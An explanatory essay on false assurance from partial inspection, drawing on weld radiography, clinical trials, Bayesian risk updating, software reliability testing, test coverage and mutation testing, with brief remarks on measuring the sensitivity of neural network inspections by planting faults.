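# False assurance from partial inspection: cases from other fields and their bearing on neural networks

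## What does a clean inspection result claim?

A partial inspection covers only part of a thing or can detect only some of its faults. Most inspections are partial. An auditor reads a sample of a company's transactions, and a doctor screening for cancer works from images in which some tumours hardly show. When such an inspection finds nothing, people can become more confident that the thing is safe than the inspection justifies. This excess confidence is called false assurance. It occurs in software testing, finance, medicine, security and engineering, and people who inspect neural networks now have to consider it too.

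In an invented example, a contractor builds pipework with 1,000 welds for a chemical plant. An inspector picks 200 of the welds at random, X-rays them and sees no cracks on the films. She writes "no defects found" on her inspection sheet and signs it. Her sheet is a clean result, meaning an inspection outcome with no reported fault.

Suppose that ten of the 1,000 welds are cracked, though nobody at the plant can know this. The base rate, the share of welds that have the fault before inspection, is then 1%. Five of the cracks are open and five are tight. X-ray film darkens where the beam has passed through less metal, so an open crack can leave a line on the film, but assume that a tight one leaves no mark. The inspector spots an open crack four times out of five. Her sensitivity, the probability that she reports a fault when one is present, is therefore 80% for open cracks, zero for tight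 ones, and 40% for all ten together. Suppose also that her false alarm rate, the probability that she reports a fault when none is present, is one in 1,000, because she occasionally mistakes a harmless mark for a crack.

Her 200 welds happen to include two of the cracked ones. One crack is tight and leaves no trace. The other is open, but it is among the one in five that she overlooks. Her result on each of these welds is a false negative, meaning a clean result on something that has the fault. She gave no result on the other eight cracked welds, so individually they are not false negatives. But if the owner is asking about the whole plant, the signed sheet is itself a false negative, because it is a clean result on a plant with cracks in it. It is therefore useful to ask whether a quoted error rate refers to individual parts or to the whole.

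The last term is scope: what the inspection examined, and for which kinds of fault. Hers was 200 welds and open cracks.

### Found and present

"No fault found" describes what the inspector saw on her films, not the condition of the steel. In the example, her report is true even though the steel has a fault, and nobody has lied or broken a rule. To conclude that no fault is present, the owner needs two more premises. The first is that the inspector looked everywhere a fault could be, and for every kind of fault that matters. The second is that she would have noticed any such fault where she looked. The first premise depends on the inspection's scope and the second on its sensitivity.

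Improving either coverage or detection does little for the other. If the inspector could detect every crack but still checked only her 200 welds, she would find one crack and leave nine in the plant. If she checked all 1,000 welds with her current ability to detect cracks, she would find about four and miss the other six. Five of those six are tight cracks that she would miss even if she filmed them every day for a year.

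The same mistake occurs in clinical trials. Researchers often call a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object that the word wrongly implies that the trial showed that there is no difference. They cite a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers reported calculating that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the researchers thought worth detecting. It found no significant difference, and they concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

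The slogan in that title is too strong if taken literally. If a search had a good chance of finding something that was there, then finding nothing is evidence that it was absent, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated. The bleeding trial had almost no such chance, and the inspector with her 200 films had a modest one.

### What the scope leaves out

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in *Inspection/Non Destructive Testing*, its guide to inspecting hazardous plant, that a well-chosen technique can give confidence only that a component is free of "defects of the type which the technique was capable of detecting". An inspector's choice of technique therefore limits what a clean result covers, even if she had no particular defect in mind. HSE also criticises contractors' reports. Some consist of little more than the words "no defects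 found", others of impressive colour plots, and both can hide the fact that the inspector examined too small an area or used a method that could not show the defect in question.

A clean result may also cover only a sample of the welds. Plant owners often inspect 10%, a figure that HSE says does not necessarily have any scientific basis. HSE accepts the inspected tenth as representative only where damage is equally likely everywhere and the owner can justify assuming that a clean tenth means a clean remainder. The inference fails if cracks are concentrated in one part of the plant, or if they occur at random, as they would where a welder occasionally does poor work. In the random case, a sample can still limit how common the cracks could be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule of thumb to surgeons, by which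 no events in n cases is compatible with a risk of up to 3/n. If 200 of 1,000 welds are inspected and found clean, and the film misses no cracks, the rule allows a rate of up to 15 cracked welds in 1,000, so the sample cannot show that the other 800 are free of cracks.

*Random radiography* (Sperko, 2005), an article for pipe fabricators, explains that under the American piping code's default, the contractor X-rays 5% of the welds in each "lot" of pipe, and if those pass, the owner accepts the whole lot. A footnote in the code warns that the unexamined items "may contain defects which further examination could disclose". Acceptance settles the contract but leaves the condition of the other 95% unknown. An owner who wants every weld free of defects that X-rays can show has to specify, and pay for, an X-ray of every weld.

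People on the same site can disagree about the scope of a finished inspection. Sperko prints a letter from a contractor who had divided a plant's piping into some 35 to 40 lots and sampled each one. After the work was finished, the owner, who had the same films, said he counted about 450 lots and demanded that the contractor pay for more X-rays.

Someone also has to define what counts as a fault. On another job that Sperko describes, at a polypropylene plant, the radiographer was rejecting 18% of the welds. He was judging them by the criteria for pipes under severe cyclic stress, because "someone" had told him to. Under the criteria for ordinary service, which allow some welds that do not penetrate the full joint, the reject rate dropped to 2%, although the steel had not improved. A clean result on an ordinary pipe can therefore include a weld with a visible imperfection that the code tolerates.

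### What the sensitivity leaves out

Clean X-ray films look much the same whether the welds are sound or the method can't detect their faults. Measuring the method's sensitivity therefore takes separate work, usually building test pieces with planted faults and counting how many of the faults inspectors find.

Munns and Schneider (1999) report a large trial of this kind. Britain's nuclear operators wanted to know how good the radiography had been when contractors built the Magnox reactor vessels in the 1950s and 1960s. The researchers used seven welded steel specimens, 50 to 114 mm thick, containing 19 large flat flaws. The flaws in six of the specimens were made deliberately. The researchers took radiographs from different angles and through different thicknesses, had two qualified radiographers read every film independently, and then cut the specimens open to measure the flaws. Detection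 got worse as the steel got thicker and as the flaw tilted away from the beam, and better as the flaw gaped wider. Even a sizeable flaw could be undetectable if it gaped too little and tilted too far.

Yet the radiographers did better overall than a simple theoretical model predicted, probably because real flaws are rough and wavy, while the model treats them as smooth slots. The trial's 312 pairings of flaw and film are good evidence about the effects of angle and thickness, but weaker evidence about cracks in general, because they come from only 19 flaws, all large. HSE, writing about cracks of any size, expects radiography to miss them in many cases. These findings need not conflict, because radiography's sensitivity depends on the flaw, its angle and the thickness of the steel.

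The false alarm rate also matters to someone who cares only about clean results. An inspector who never reports anything avoids false alarms but misses every defect. Trying to detect more can produce false alarms. HSE gives the example of an ultrasonic method that detects the weak waves scattered from the edges of a crack. The operator has to turn up the sensitivity to pick up these waves, which can lead to false alarms.

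An inspection's chance of finding a defect is the product of its scope and its sensitivity, and it can be very small. One of the guide's case studies concerns two stainless steel vessels that had spent 21 years in service holding a liquid that contained chlorides, which are known to crack stainless steel. The company had installed no leak detectors and relied on its operators to notice drips or a smell, and they noticed neither. Then one vessel leaked during a pressure test at 40 psi, though it had been taken to 70 psi when new, and investigators found thousands of cracks running right through the wall. The contents had been too thick to seep out, so the absence of drips, in effect a clean inspection result, was almost guaranteed whether or not the vessel was cracked.

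For the second vessel the examiner prescribed a dye test, in which dye soaks into surface cracks and makes them visible, on 10% of the welds. A specialist whom the firm consulted only afterwards put the chance of detection by that method at less than 30%. With nine-tenths of the welds left out, the chance of finding a given weld crack came to about 3%. HSE would want something near 95% for a highly critical inspection. Even 3% was generous as a figure for the vessel, because the first one had cracked worst in its base, which the examiner of the second could not reach. As it happened, he did find two cracks. Had he found none, his report would have told the owner next to nothing. (The same multiplication for the invented plant, a fifth of the welds at 40%, gives 8%.)

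### False negatives, false assurance and deception

The two false negatives in the invented plant are errors of the test, and the inspector may have done nothing wrong. A test with a sensitivity of 80% misses one defect in five on average, even when it is carried out correctly.

False assurance arises later, when someone reads the sheet and concludes more than the inspector wrote. One owner might read "no defects found" and tell his insurer that the pipework has no cracks. Another owner with the same sheet might notice that 800 welds went unexamined and keep her leak detectors switched on. The test has failed her in the same way, but she is not falsely assured.

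If all 1,000 welds were sound, the films would still be clean, the inspector would sign the same sheet, and the first owner would tell his insurer the same thing. His statement would now be true, but it would still be false assurance, because he would be just as confident with no better evidence. This error deserves a name even when it involves no fault and no victim, because the owner cannot tell whether his plant has a bad weld. If he removes the leak detectors because of the sheet, he will do so in either case, and if the welds are sound, nothing will happen to make him read the next sheet more carefully.

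A clean result can also be deliberately faked. HSE's *Radiograph duplication and falsification* (2023) describes a case from the construction of a large steam boiler with hundreds of tube welds. Workers had loaded two films at once, so that one exposure gave two pictures of the same weld, and then put a false number on the spare. There were signs that they had also photographed easily reached welds repeatedly and passed the pictures off as welds that were hard to reach. In another case, someone had trimmed 10 to 15 mm off a number of films. The missing strips showed defects in a part of a tank that the films had captured by accident, since poor access had exempted that part from radiography.

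A reader deceived by such films also has false assurance, because his confidence goes beyond what anyone examined, though he may have reasoned correctly from the documents he had. On the boiler job, however, the documents themselves gave reason for doubt. A radiographer could manage perhaps 10 to 20 welds in a shift, and the records showed 104 in one shift. According to HSE, the testing company's managers, the main contractor, the customer and the outside body responsible for approval all failed to see what that meant.

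The remedies for these problems have little in common, so it matters which one has occurred. Sharper film reduces false negatives, but it doesn't stop an owner from reading too much into a clean result or someone from tampering with the film by cutting it.

### Settling for a part

The plant's owner could pay for an X-ray of every weld, but people who inspect neural networks cannot inspect everything. A network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, the weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on its training material. Programmers write the training procedure but do not write the behaviour line by line, the way they do with ordinary software. Neural network inspection means examining the weights and internal activity, as well as the outputs, to learn what the network computes. Researchers can copy out every weight, but they can explain only part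 of what the weights do in combination, and they cannot try every input. Any clean result, such as finding no harmful tendency, therefore comes from a partial inspection. Researchers have to measure the sensitivity of that inspection, for example by planting a fault and seeing whether they find it.

These limits don't justify skipping inspection. HSE points out that non-destructive testing is often the only way to learn about the condition of a working plant, and sampling helps even when it misses a bad weld. Sperko thinks an owner who pays for random X-rays is really buying the contractor's "undivided attention". Welders who know their work may be X-rayed clean the joint better, align the pipes more carefully and take longer over the first pass. The effect depends on timing, and he considers X-rays taken weeks after the job a waste of money.

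The American pressure-vessel code likewise calls spot X-rays an effective inspection tool but warns that a vessel accepted under the spot rules "may still contain defects", in a note reproduced in *Progressive Weld Sampling for ASME Piping and Vessels*. The dispute is over what an owner may claim in writing after the inspection. The invented inspection supports the statement "No open cracks were seen in 200 welds picked at random, using a method that finds four in five such cracks", but not "The pipework is free of cracks".

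## How much should a clean result lower the estimated risk?

An owner who receives a clean inspection report has some reason to worry less than before. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the change. It needs three numbers: the base rate p, the sensitivity s and the false alarm rate f. After a clean result, the probability of a fault is

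p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 100 of a factory's 1,000 valves are faulty, so p is 10%, and that the inspection has a sensitivity of 90% and no false alarms. The inspector catches 90 of the faulty valves and passes the other ten, along with all 900 sound ones. Of the 910 valves that passed, ten are faulty, or about 1.1%. The formula's numerator represents the faulty valves that pass, and its denominator represents all the valves that pass.

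A less sensitive inspection lowers the risk much less. At a sensitivity of 50% the probability falls from 10% to 5.3%, and at 10% it falls only to 9.1%. At zero it stays at 10%, however thick the report. Other base rates, again without false alarms, give these probabilities of a fault after a clean result:

| Sensitivity | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
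| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

The same clean result from the same good inspection can leave a risk of one in 1,000 or one in eleven, depending on how common faults were to begin with. A clean result from a poor inspection barely lowers the estimated risk. For HSE's second stainless steel vessel, the dye test had only about a 3% chance of finding a given weld crack, so an owner who put the chance of a crack at 50% should have lowered it only to 49% after a clean report.

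False alarms also weaken a clean result, because they remove sound items from the group that passes. With p at 10% and s at 50%, a false alarm rate f of 20% raises the risk after a clean result from 5.3% to 6.5%. If f equals s, a clean result doesn't lower the estimated risk at all. For example, an inspector who judges each valve by coin toss has a sensitivity of 50%, but he also rejects half of the sound valves, so the valves he passes are faulty just as often as the ones he rejects.

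### When nobody knows the sensitivity

The worked cases assume that someone knows s, but often nobody does. For one clean result, the average of the plausible values of s is enough, because the formula uses only the chance that a faulty item passes, which depends only on that average. Someone who thinks that s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 should use 50% and get 5.3%, the same answer as someone who knows that s is exactly 50%.

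The two cases give different results when the inspection is repeated. Suppose an item passes five times. If s is known to be 50%, and each inspection misses independently of the others, a faulty item has a one in 32 chance of passing all five, and the remaining risk is about 0.35%. If s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the same unknown value applies every time, the chance of five misses is the average of (1 − s)⁵, which is one in six. The remaining risk is then about 1.8%, roughly five times as high, and reducing it to 0.35% would take 31 clean results.

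This is because a run of clean results can mean either that there is no fault or that the inspection is bad at finding it. If the item is faulty, five misses in a row lower the average plausible sensitivity from 50% to about 14%, so a sixth clean result barely lowers the estimated risk. In the extreme case, the method either always finds this kind of fault or never does, with even odds. The first clean result then lowers the risk from 10% to 5.3%, and the next hundred don't change it.

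The invented pipework is close to that extreme because half of its cracks are tight and leave no mark on film. A randomly chosen weld has a 1% chance of being cracked before it is filmed, 0.6% after one clean film and still 0.5% after five. An owner who treated the five films as independent, each with the overall miss rate of 60%, would have estimated 0.08%.

Software engineers met the same difficulty when they tried to build reliable systems from several unreliable programs. Separate teams write three versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority output, so it fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, the system should fail about three times in a trillion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research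 Center, Butler and Finelli (1993) report that when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why versions of a program can fail on the same inputs even when the teams that wrote them never spoke to each other. Some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is hard, so the next version is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Similarly, a second radiographer is more likely than usual to miss a crack that the first one missed, because the crack may be faint.

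A period without joint failures also does not establish independence. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing, about 8,800 hours, would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would claim a system failure rate of about 3 in 100 million per hour, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

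### Planted faults

To estimate the sensitivity s rather than guess it, someone can plant known faults, have inspectors look for them without knowing where they are, and record the share they find. Software testers do this with small deliberate bugs, a practice called mutation testing, and researchers have begun to do it with neural networks.

Suppose that the inspectors find all 20 planted faults. The 95% lower bound on their true sensitivity, s, is then 86%, because inspectors with that sensitivity would still find all 20 about one time in twenty. If they had missed one, the bound would have been 78%.

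The lower bound on s is cautious, and the risk after a single clean result depends on the average value of s. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this average, which they apply to software projects. Starting from ignorance, the expected chance of success on the next trial after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 95% for 20 out of 20. At a base rate of 10%, a later clean result on a real item then leaves a risk of about 0.5%, or 1.5% using the lower bound. Both are well below the 5.3% that would remain under total ignorance about s.

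These estimates hold only for faults like those planted. Suppose that one real fault in five is of a kind the method can't detect, and that nobody thought to plant any of those. The average sensitivity to real faults is then about 76%, and the remaining risk is 2.6%, five times the figure from the trial. Planting another 2,000 faults of the original kind, and finding every one, would lower the remaining risk only to 2.2%. This weakness is serious because people plant the faults they can imagine and manufacture, and they tend to design their inspections around the same ones.

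### Detection and crack size

When inspectors check aircraft parts for cracks, sensitivity depends so strongly on crack size that a single percentage would be misleading. Engineers use a probability-of-detection curve instead. They collect specimens with cracks of many known sizes, mix in some without cracks, and have several inspectors examine them under realistic conditions. They then fit a curve to the hits and misses, often using a model in which the log-odds of detection increase linearly with the logarithm of crack size. Plotted against crack size, the curve is S-shaped, starting near zero for tiny cracks and rising towards 100%.

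Suppose the curve in a trial reaches 90% at 1.5 mm. Because the engineers had a limited number of specimens, they also draw a lower 95% confidence limit, which reaches 90% only at 2 mm. They then quote 2 mm as the crack size found with 90% probability at 95% confidence, written a90/95. If they repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the trials would give a size whose true chance of detection is at least 90%.

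The figure allows for inspectors missing as many as one in ten 2 mm cracks. An airline needs to know how large a crack could escape detection, so the smallest crack found in the trial has little bearing on safety.

The planted-fault arithmetic applies directly to a trial at a single crack size. If the true chance of detection were only 90%, inspectors would find all of 29 cracks less than 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 29 demonstrates at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 28 falls just short. If one miss is allowed, inspectors must find 45 out of 46.

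The engineering approach called damage tolerance is a good example of how to read a clean result. Engineers assume that a part that has passed inspection still contains a crack about as large as the inspection could plausibly have missed. They calculate how many flights that crack would need to grow to a dangerous length, and schedule the next inspection well before then. The clean result therefore justifies using the part only for a limited time.

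### No failures in n trials

The usual formula for a margin of error fails when nothing has gone wrong in a run of trials, because it gives zero, as if 20 uneventful operations proved that a complication can't happen. Eypasch and colleagues recommended that surgeons use the "rule of three" instead, which gives an upper limit on the risk. If an event has probability r on each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives a limit of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies the rule to a proofreader who has found no typos in 20 pages. The proofreader can estimate that fewer than 15% of pages have one, or fewer than 1.5% after 200 clean pages.

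(The lower bound for planted faults is the mirror image. Finding n out of n gives a sensitivity of at least about 1 − 3/n, or 85% for 20 out of 20, close to the exact 86%.)

The rule assumes the proofreader notices every typo. If she notices only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(ns). For the 200 clean films in the invented pipework, the simple rule gave an upper bound of 15 cracked welds per 1,000. With the inspector's actual sensitivity of 40%, the bound rises to about 37 per 1,000.

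A 95% confidence bound means that if the true rate were any higher, a run this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is lower, which would require some kind of base rate, as in Bayes' theorem. The bound is also deliberately pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds in one calculation compounds the pessimism beyond the 5% level and may lead an analyst to compare treatments badly.

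### Why testing can't prove very high reliability

The amount of checking that the rule of three requires is manageable in proofreading but not in aircraft testing. Littlewood and Strigini write that the most frequently quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation in civil transport aeroplanes. Under the rule, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft.

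Butler and Finelli start from a slightly different target, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten. Even then, a single failure would give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

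Running the tests faster than real time helps with some systems. If a program receives one input a day in service, and testers can feed it one every tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to about 16 months. But a flight-control computer takes in ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time between inputs to remove.

Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't make the method work either, because the bugs that often cause failures appear first and those that rarely do remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the record of one experimental program, in which each repair had made failures rarer. On that trend, the program would have reached the target after 23 repairs, but the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000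 years to appear.

A target of one failure per billion hours is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Software that reliable may exist, but nobody can establish its reliability by testing before it goes into service.

Littlewood and Strigini make the point in Bayesian terms. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, she should then give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. After a thousand clean hours, she should give it a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand and only a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. For even odds of surviving a billion more, she would have to watch it for a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini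 admit that their model of ignorance is debatable, but no reasonable alternative closes a gap of several orders of magnitude between the hours observed and the hours predicted. If an observer tests for a thousand hours and ends up expecting a million, she must already have believed in the million before the test.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, uses the design example of a habitat with a 99% chance of surviving a century. By the rule of three, demonstrating that level of safety would take some 30,000 habitat-years without a catastrophe, so ten years of successful operation by a prototype can't show that the design achieves it. The paper notes that aviation combines calculated probabilities with judgements about the quality of the design, rather than relying on a billion failure-free hours.

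### Starting from a partial belief

If testing alone can't justify a claim, some of the support has to come from prior belief, and the assessor needs to be able to defend that belief. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could defend such a detailed opinion, and when the tests have shown no failures, the invented details can determine the result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out an early version of a more cautious method, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what she can justify, for instance that she is 90% sure the system meets its design goal. The calculation then finds the least favourable conclusion that any detailed opinion consistent with this statement would produce.

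Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the conservative method to self-driving cars. American human drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Using classical statistics, a RAND Corporation study found that a car would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers, a figure that follows from the rule of three. Under the conservative method, an assessor who is already 90% sure, from the car's design and safety systems, that it is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

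The result can be checked with the formula for a clean inspection. Here the fault is that the car is more dangerous than a human driver, and its base rate is 10%. The fault is hardest to detect when the car is only just worse than a human, and such a car has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without killing anyone. In this least favourable case, the test drive has a sensitivity of about 53%, and a clean result lowers the risk from 10% to 5%. Most of the assurance comes from the assessor's 90% confidence, before the test, that the car was no more dangerous than a human driver. The saving in miles depends on her being able to justify that figure.

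A clean record is also direct evidence only about the version that was tested. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the company updates the software after the car has driven its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs about 19 million further miles without a fatality. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version drove.

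An assessor who assumes less about the details of her prior belief may need many more failure-free tests to reach the same conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants 99% confidence that a safety program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If she treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If she specifies only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of three ranges, with the same odds as before, she needs between about 39,000 and 47,000. The larger figure comes from a worst-case prior that puts all the probability on a few isolated values. Nobody actually holds that prior, but she has specified nothing that rules it out, so the difference measures how much of the original conclusion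 depended on unsupported detail. The calculation still assumes that failures on different demands are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the answer considerably.

The safety argument may be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of an assessor who is 99% confident that the chance of an accident per flight is at most one in a billion, and who thinks it is at most one in 1,000 if she is mistaken. She should put the risk for the next flight at no more than 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so halving the doubt would halve the bound. Tightening the claim to one in a trillion would change it very little.

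Accident-free operation reduces the doubt slowly. An assessor who is 80% confident in a claimed accident rate of one in 100,000 per demand needs 1,000 accident-free demands before they can believe even a rate of one in 10,000. The risk is therefore highest when a system is new, which is a reason to begin with few copies. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes managing the roll-out on that basis, with each period of safe operation justifying somewhat more operation in the next.

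## Does high test coverage show that software is correct?

Programmers check software with a suite of tests, each of which runs part of the program and reports a pass or a failure. When every test passes, the programmer still needs to know how sensitive the suite is, meaning how well it detects faults. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) point out in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that the obvious way to measure sensitivity is to compare the faults the suite finds with a list of all the program's faults, but anyone with that list would not need the tests. Many teams instead measure coverage, which is how much of the program the tests run.

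Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements (roughly, its lines) that ran during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of its branches that the tests took. An "if" has two branches, one for true and one for false, and full branch coverage requires the tests to take both.

Suppose that a shop charges £5 for delivery but delivers orders of £50 or more free. Its programmer writes this function:

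```
def delivery_fee(total):
    fee = 5
    if total > 50:
        fee = 1
    return fee
```

The function has two faults. The 1 should be a 0, and the ">" should be ">=" ("at least"), because an order of exactly £50 qualifies.

The programmer's first test runs the function on an order of £60. Every line runs, so statement coverage is 100%. She adds a second test with an order of £20, which takes the other branch, and branch coverage reaches 100% too. Both tests pass even though the function overcharges the customer with the £60 order by £1, because neither test compares the fee with the correct one.

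She then adds the missing checks that delivery is free for the £60 order and costs £5 for the £20 order. The £60 test now fails, so she changes the 1 to a 0, and both tests pass. The function still charges £5 on an order of exactly £50, because she never wrote a test for that case. Coverage was already 100% before she added the checks, and it has not changed. It also cannot count lines that she forgot to write. If the shop meant to charge for overseas delivery but the function ignores the address, her tests can run every line and still miss the fault.

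Aviation regulators ask for more than branch coverage. The standard DO-178B requires the most critical software on an aircraft to have full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For each decision that combines several conditions, the programmer must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. If the shop restricts free delivery to members, the order must be large enough *and* the customer must be a member. Testing a member spending £60 and a non-member spending £20 gives full branch coverage, but both would get the right fee even if the programmer had typed "or" for "and". For MC/DC, she has to test a member spending £60, a member spending £20 and a non-member spending £60. With "or" in the code, the last two would wrongly get free delivery. These three tests would still miss the fault at exactly £50.

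### Coverage and fault-finding

Test suites with higher coverage tend to find more faults, but researchers disagree about why. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs, including a database, a chart library and a compiler of 724,000 lines. For each program, they drew random suites of three tests, ten tests, 30 tests and so on from the developers' own tests, with 1,000 suites of each size and 31,000 in all. They used a tool to make thousands of copies of each program, each with one small artificial fault, and recorded the share of these faults that each suite detected.

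Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the correlation with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by faults detected, and zero if the rankings are unrelated. For statement coverage, tau was between 0.81 and 0.95 in the five programs. But a suite with more tests usually has more coverage and also detects more faults. When they compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

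They also calculated the share of faults that each suite detected, counting only faults on lines it had run. This is closer to a measure of sensitivity. For the database, this share fell as coverage rose (tau was −0.35), because the suites with more coverage contained tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the faults in it.

Stricter kinds of coverage ranked the suites in almost the same order as statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that teams shouldn't use a coverage figure as a quality target, and that the aviation rule may add expense without necessarily adding quality. Their evidence on aviation is thin, though, because they measured a criterion closely related to MC/DC rather than MC/DC itself, and their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, whereas the rule requires 100%. Some earlier studies had found that coverage made a difference only when it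 was close to 100%.

Holmes later joined a team that criticised the way he and Inozemtseva had controlled for size. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that a test suite grows because developers notice something untested and write a test for it, not because they set out to write 100 tests. If coverage helps partly by prompting developers to write more tests, comparing suites of equal size leaves out part of its benefit. Coverage and size are also so closely linked that holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, regardless of which one causes more faults to be found.

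They found a further problem in a 2018 study that applied the same design to real faults, one at a time. For one fault in the compiler, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect it. About 91% of suites made from a random tenth of the tests will include at least one of those 23 and detect the fault, so results vary little between suites. Even a perfect predictor could then reach a correlation of only 0.56, and a reader might mistake it for a moderate predictor.

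Chen and colleagues built test suites the way a developer might. For each of 231 real faults, they went through the existing tests in random order and kept a test only if it ran some code that the earlier ones had not. These suites were more likely to detect the fault than the same number of tests picked without regard to coverage, so coverage helped beyond the effect of suite size. However, for every fault, the pool already contained at least one test that could detect it. The experiment shows that coverage helps to choose among existing tests, which would not have helped the shop's programmer, who had no £50 test.

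Groce and colleagues had objected to the random suites on other grounds, arguing that random subsets of one suite differ only by luck and that nobody in practice needs to choose between them. They tested two versions of Mozilla's JavaScript engine, using 192 suites for each version, and generated each suite through 30 minutes of automatic random testing. Coverage correlated modestly with the number of real faults found, at 0.31 for one version and 0.36 for the other. But half the suites came from an improved test generator, which typically achieves better coverage and finds more faults. When they split each version's suites by generator, the correlation disappeared in three of the four groups.

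So coverage helped to identify the better generator, which is useful when a team has to choose between methods, but it mostly could not show which of two suites from the same generator was better. Many managers assume coverage shows much more than this when they set a target of, say, 90%, which a team can reach with tests that run the code without checking its results.

### Mutation testing

The artificial faults in the 2014 study came from mutation testing, which measures whether a test suite detects faults as well as what code it runs. A tool starts with a program that passes all its tests, makes one small change, such as to a number or a comparison sign, and runs the suite on the altered copy, called a mutant. The suite "kills" the mutant if any test fails; otherwise, the mutant survives. The tool repeats this with a different change to the original program each time, often tens of thousands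 of times for a large program. The suite's mutation score is the proportion of mutants it kills, counting only those that behave differently from the original.

For the delivery function, one mutant might set the standard fee to £6. The programmer's first two tests, which check nothing, would both pass, showing that they are useless despite their 100% coverage. Once she has added the checks, the £20 test kills this mutant. Another mutant changes ">" to ">=". It survives because it gives the right fee at both £20 and £60. In working out why it survived, she asks what should happen at exactly £50 and finds that her program should have used ">=".

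Some surviving mutants reveal no gap in the tests. If a loop counts up from zero in ones and stops when the counter equals 10, a mutant that stops at "10 or more" does the same thing, so no test can kill it. No program can pick out all such equivalent mutants, and people make mistakes when they try. Inozemtseva and Holmes had almost 148,000 mutants, too many to read, so they treated any mutant that the developers' full suite missed as equivalent. This meant discarding 35% of the mutants for Apache POI. Some of the discarded mutants were probably not equivalent but real faults that the developers' tests had missed, which someone relying on a clean result would most want to know about.

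Mutants, like any planted faults, may not resemble real ones. Mutation testing assumes that programmers write code that is nearly right and that tests which detect simple faults will usually detect complicated ones. Groce and colleagues find the evidence for both assumptions "interesting but not completely compelling". They add that mutation tools spread mutants evenly through a program, and a test can't detect a mutant on a line it never runs. Coverage may therefore predict how well tests detect mutants better than how well they detect real bugs, because real bugs are distributed much less evenly.

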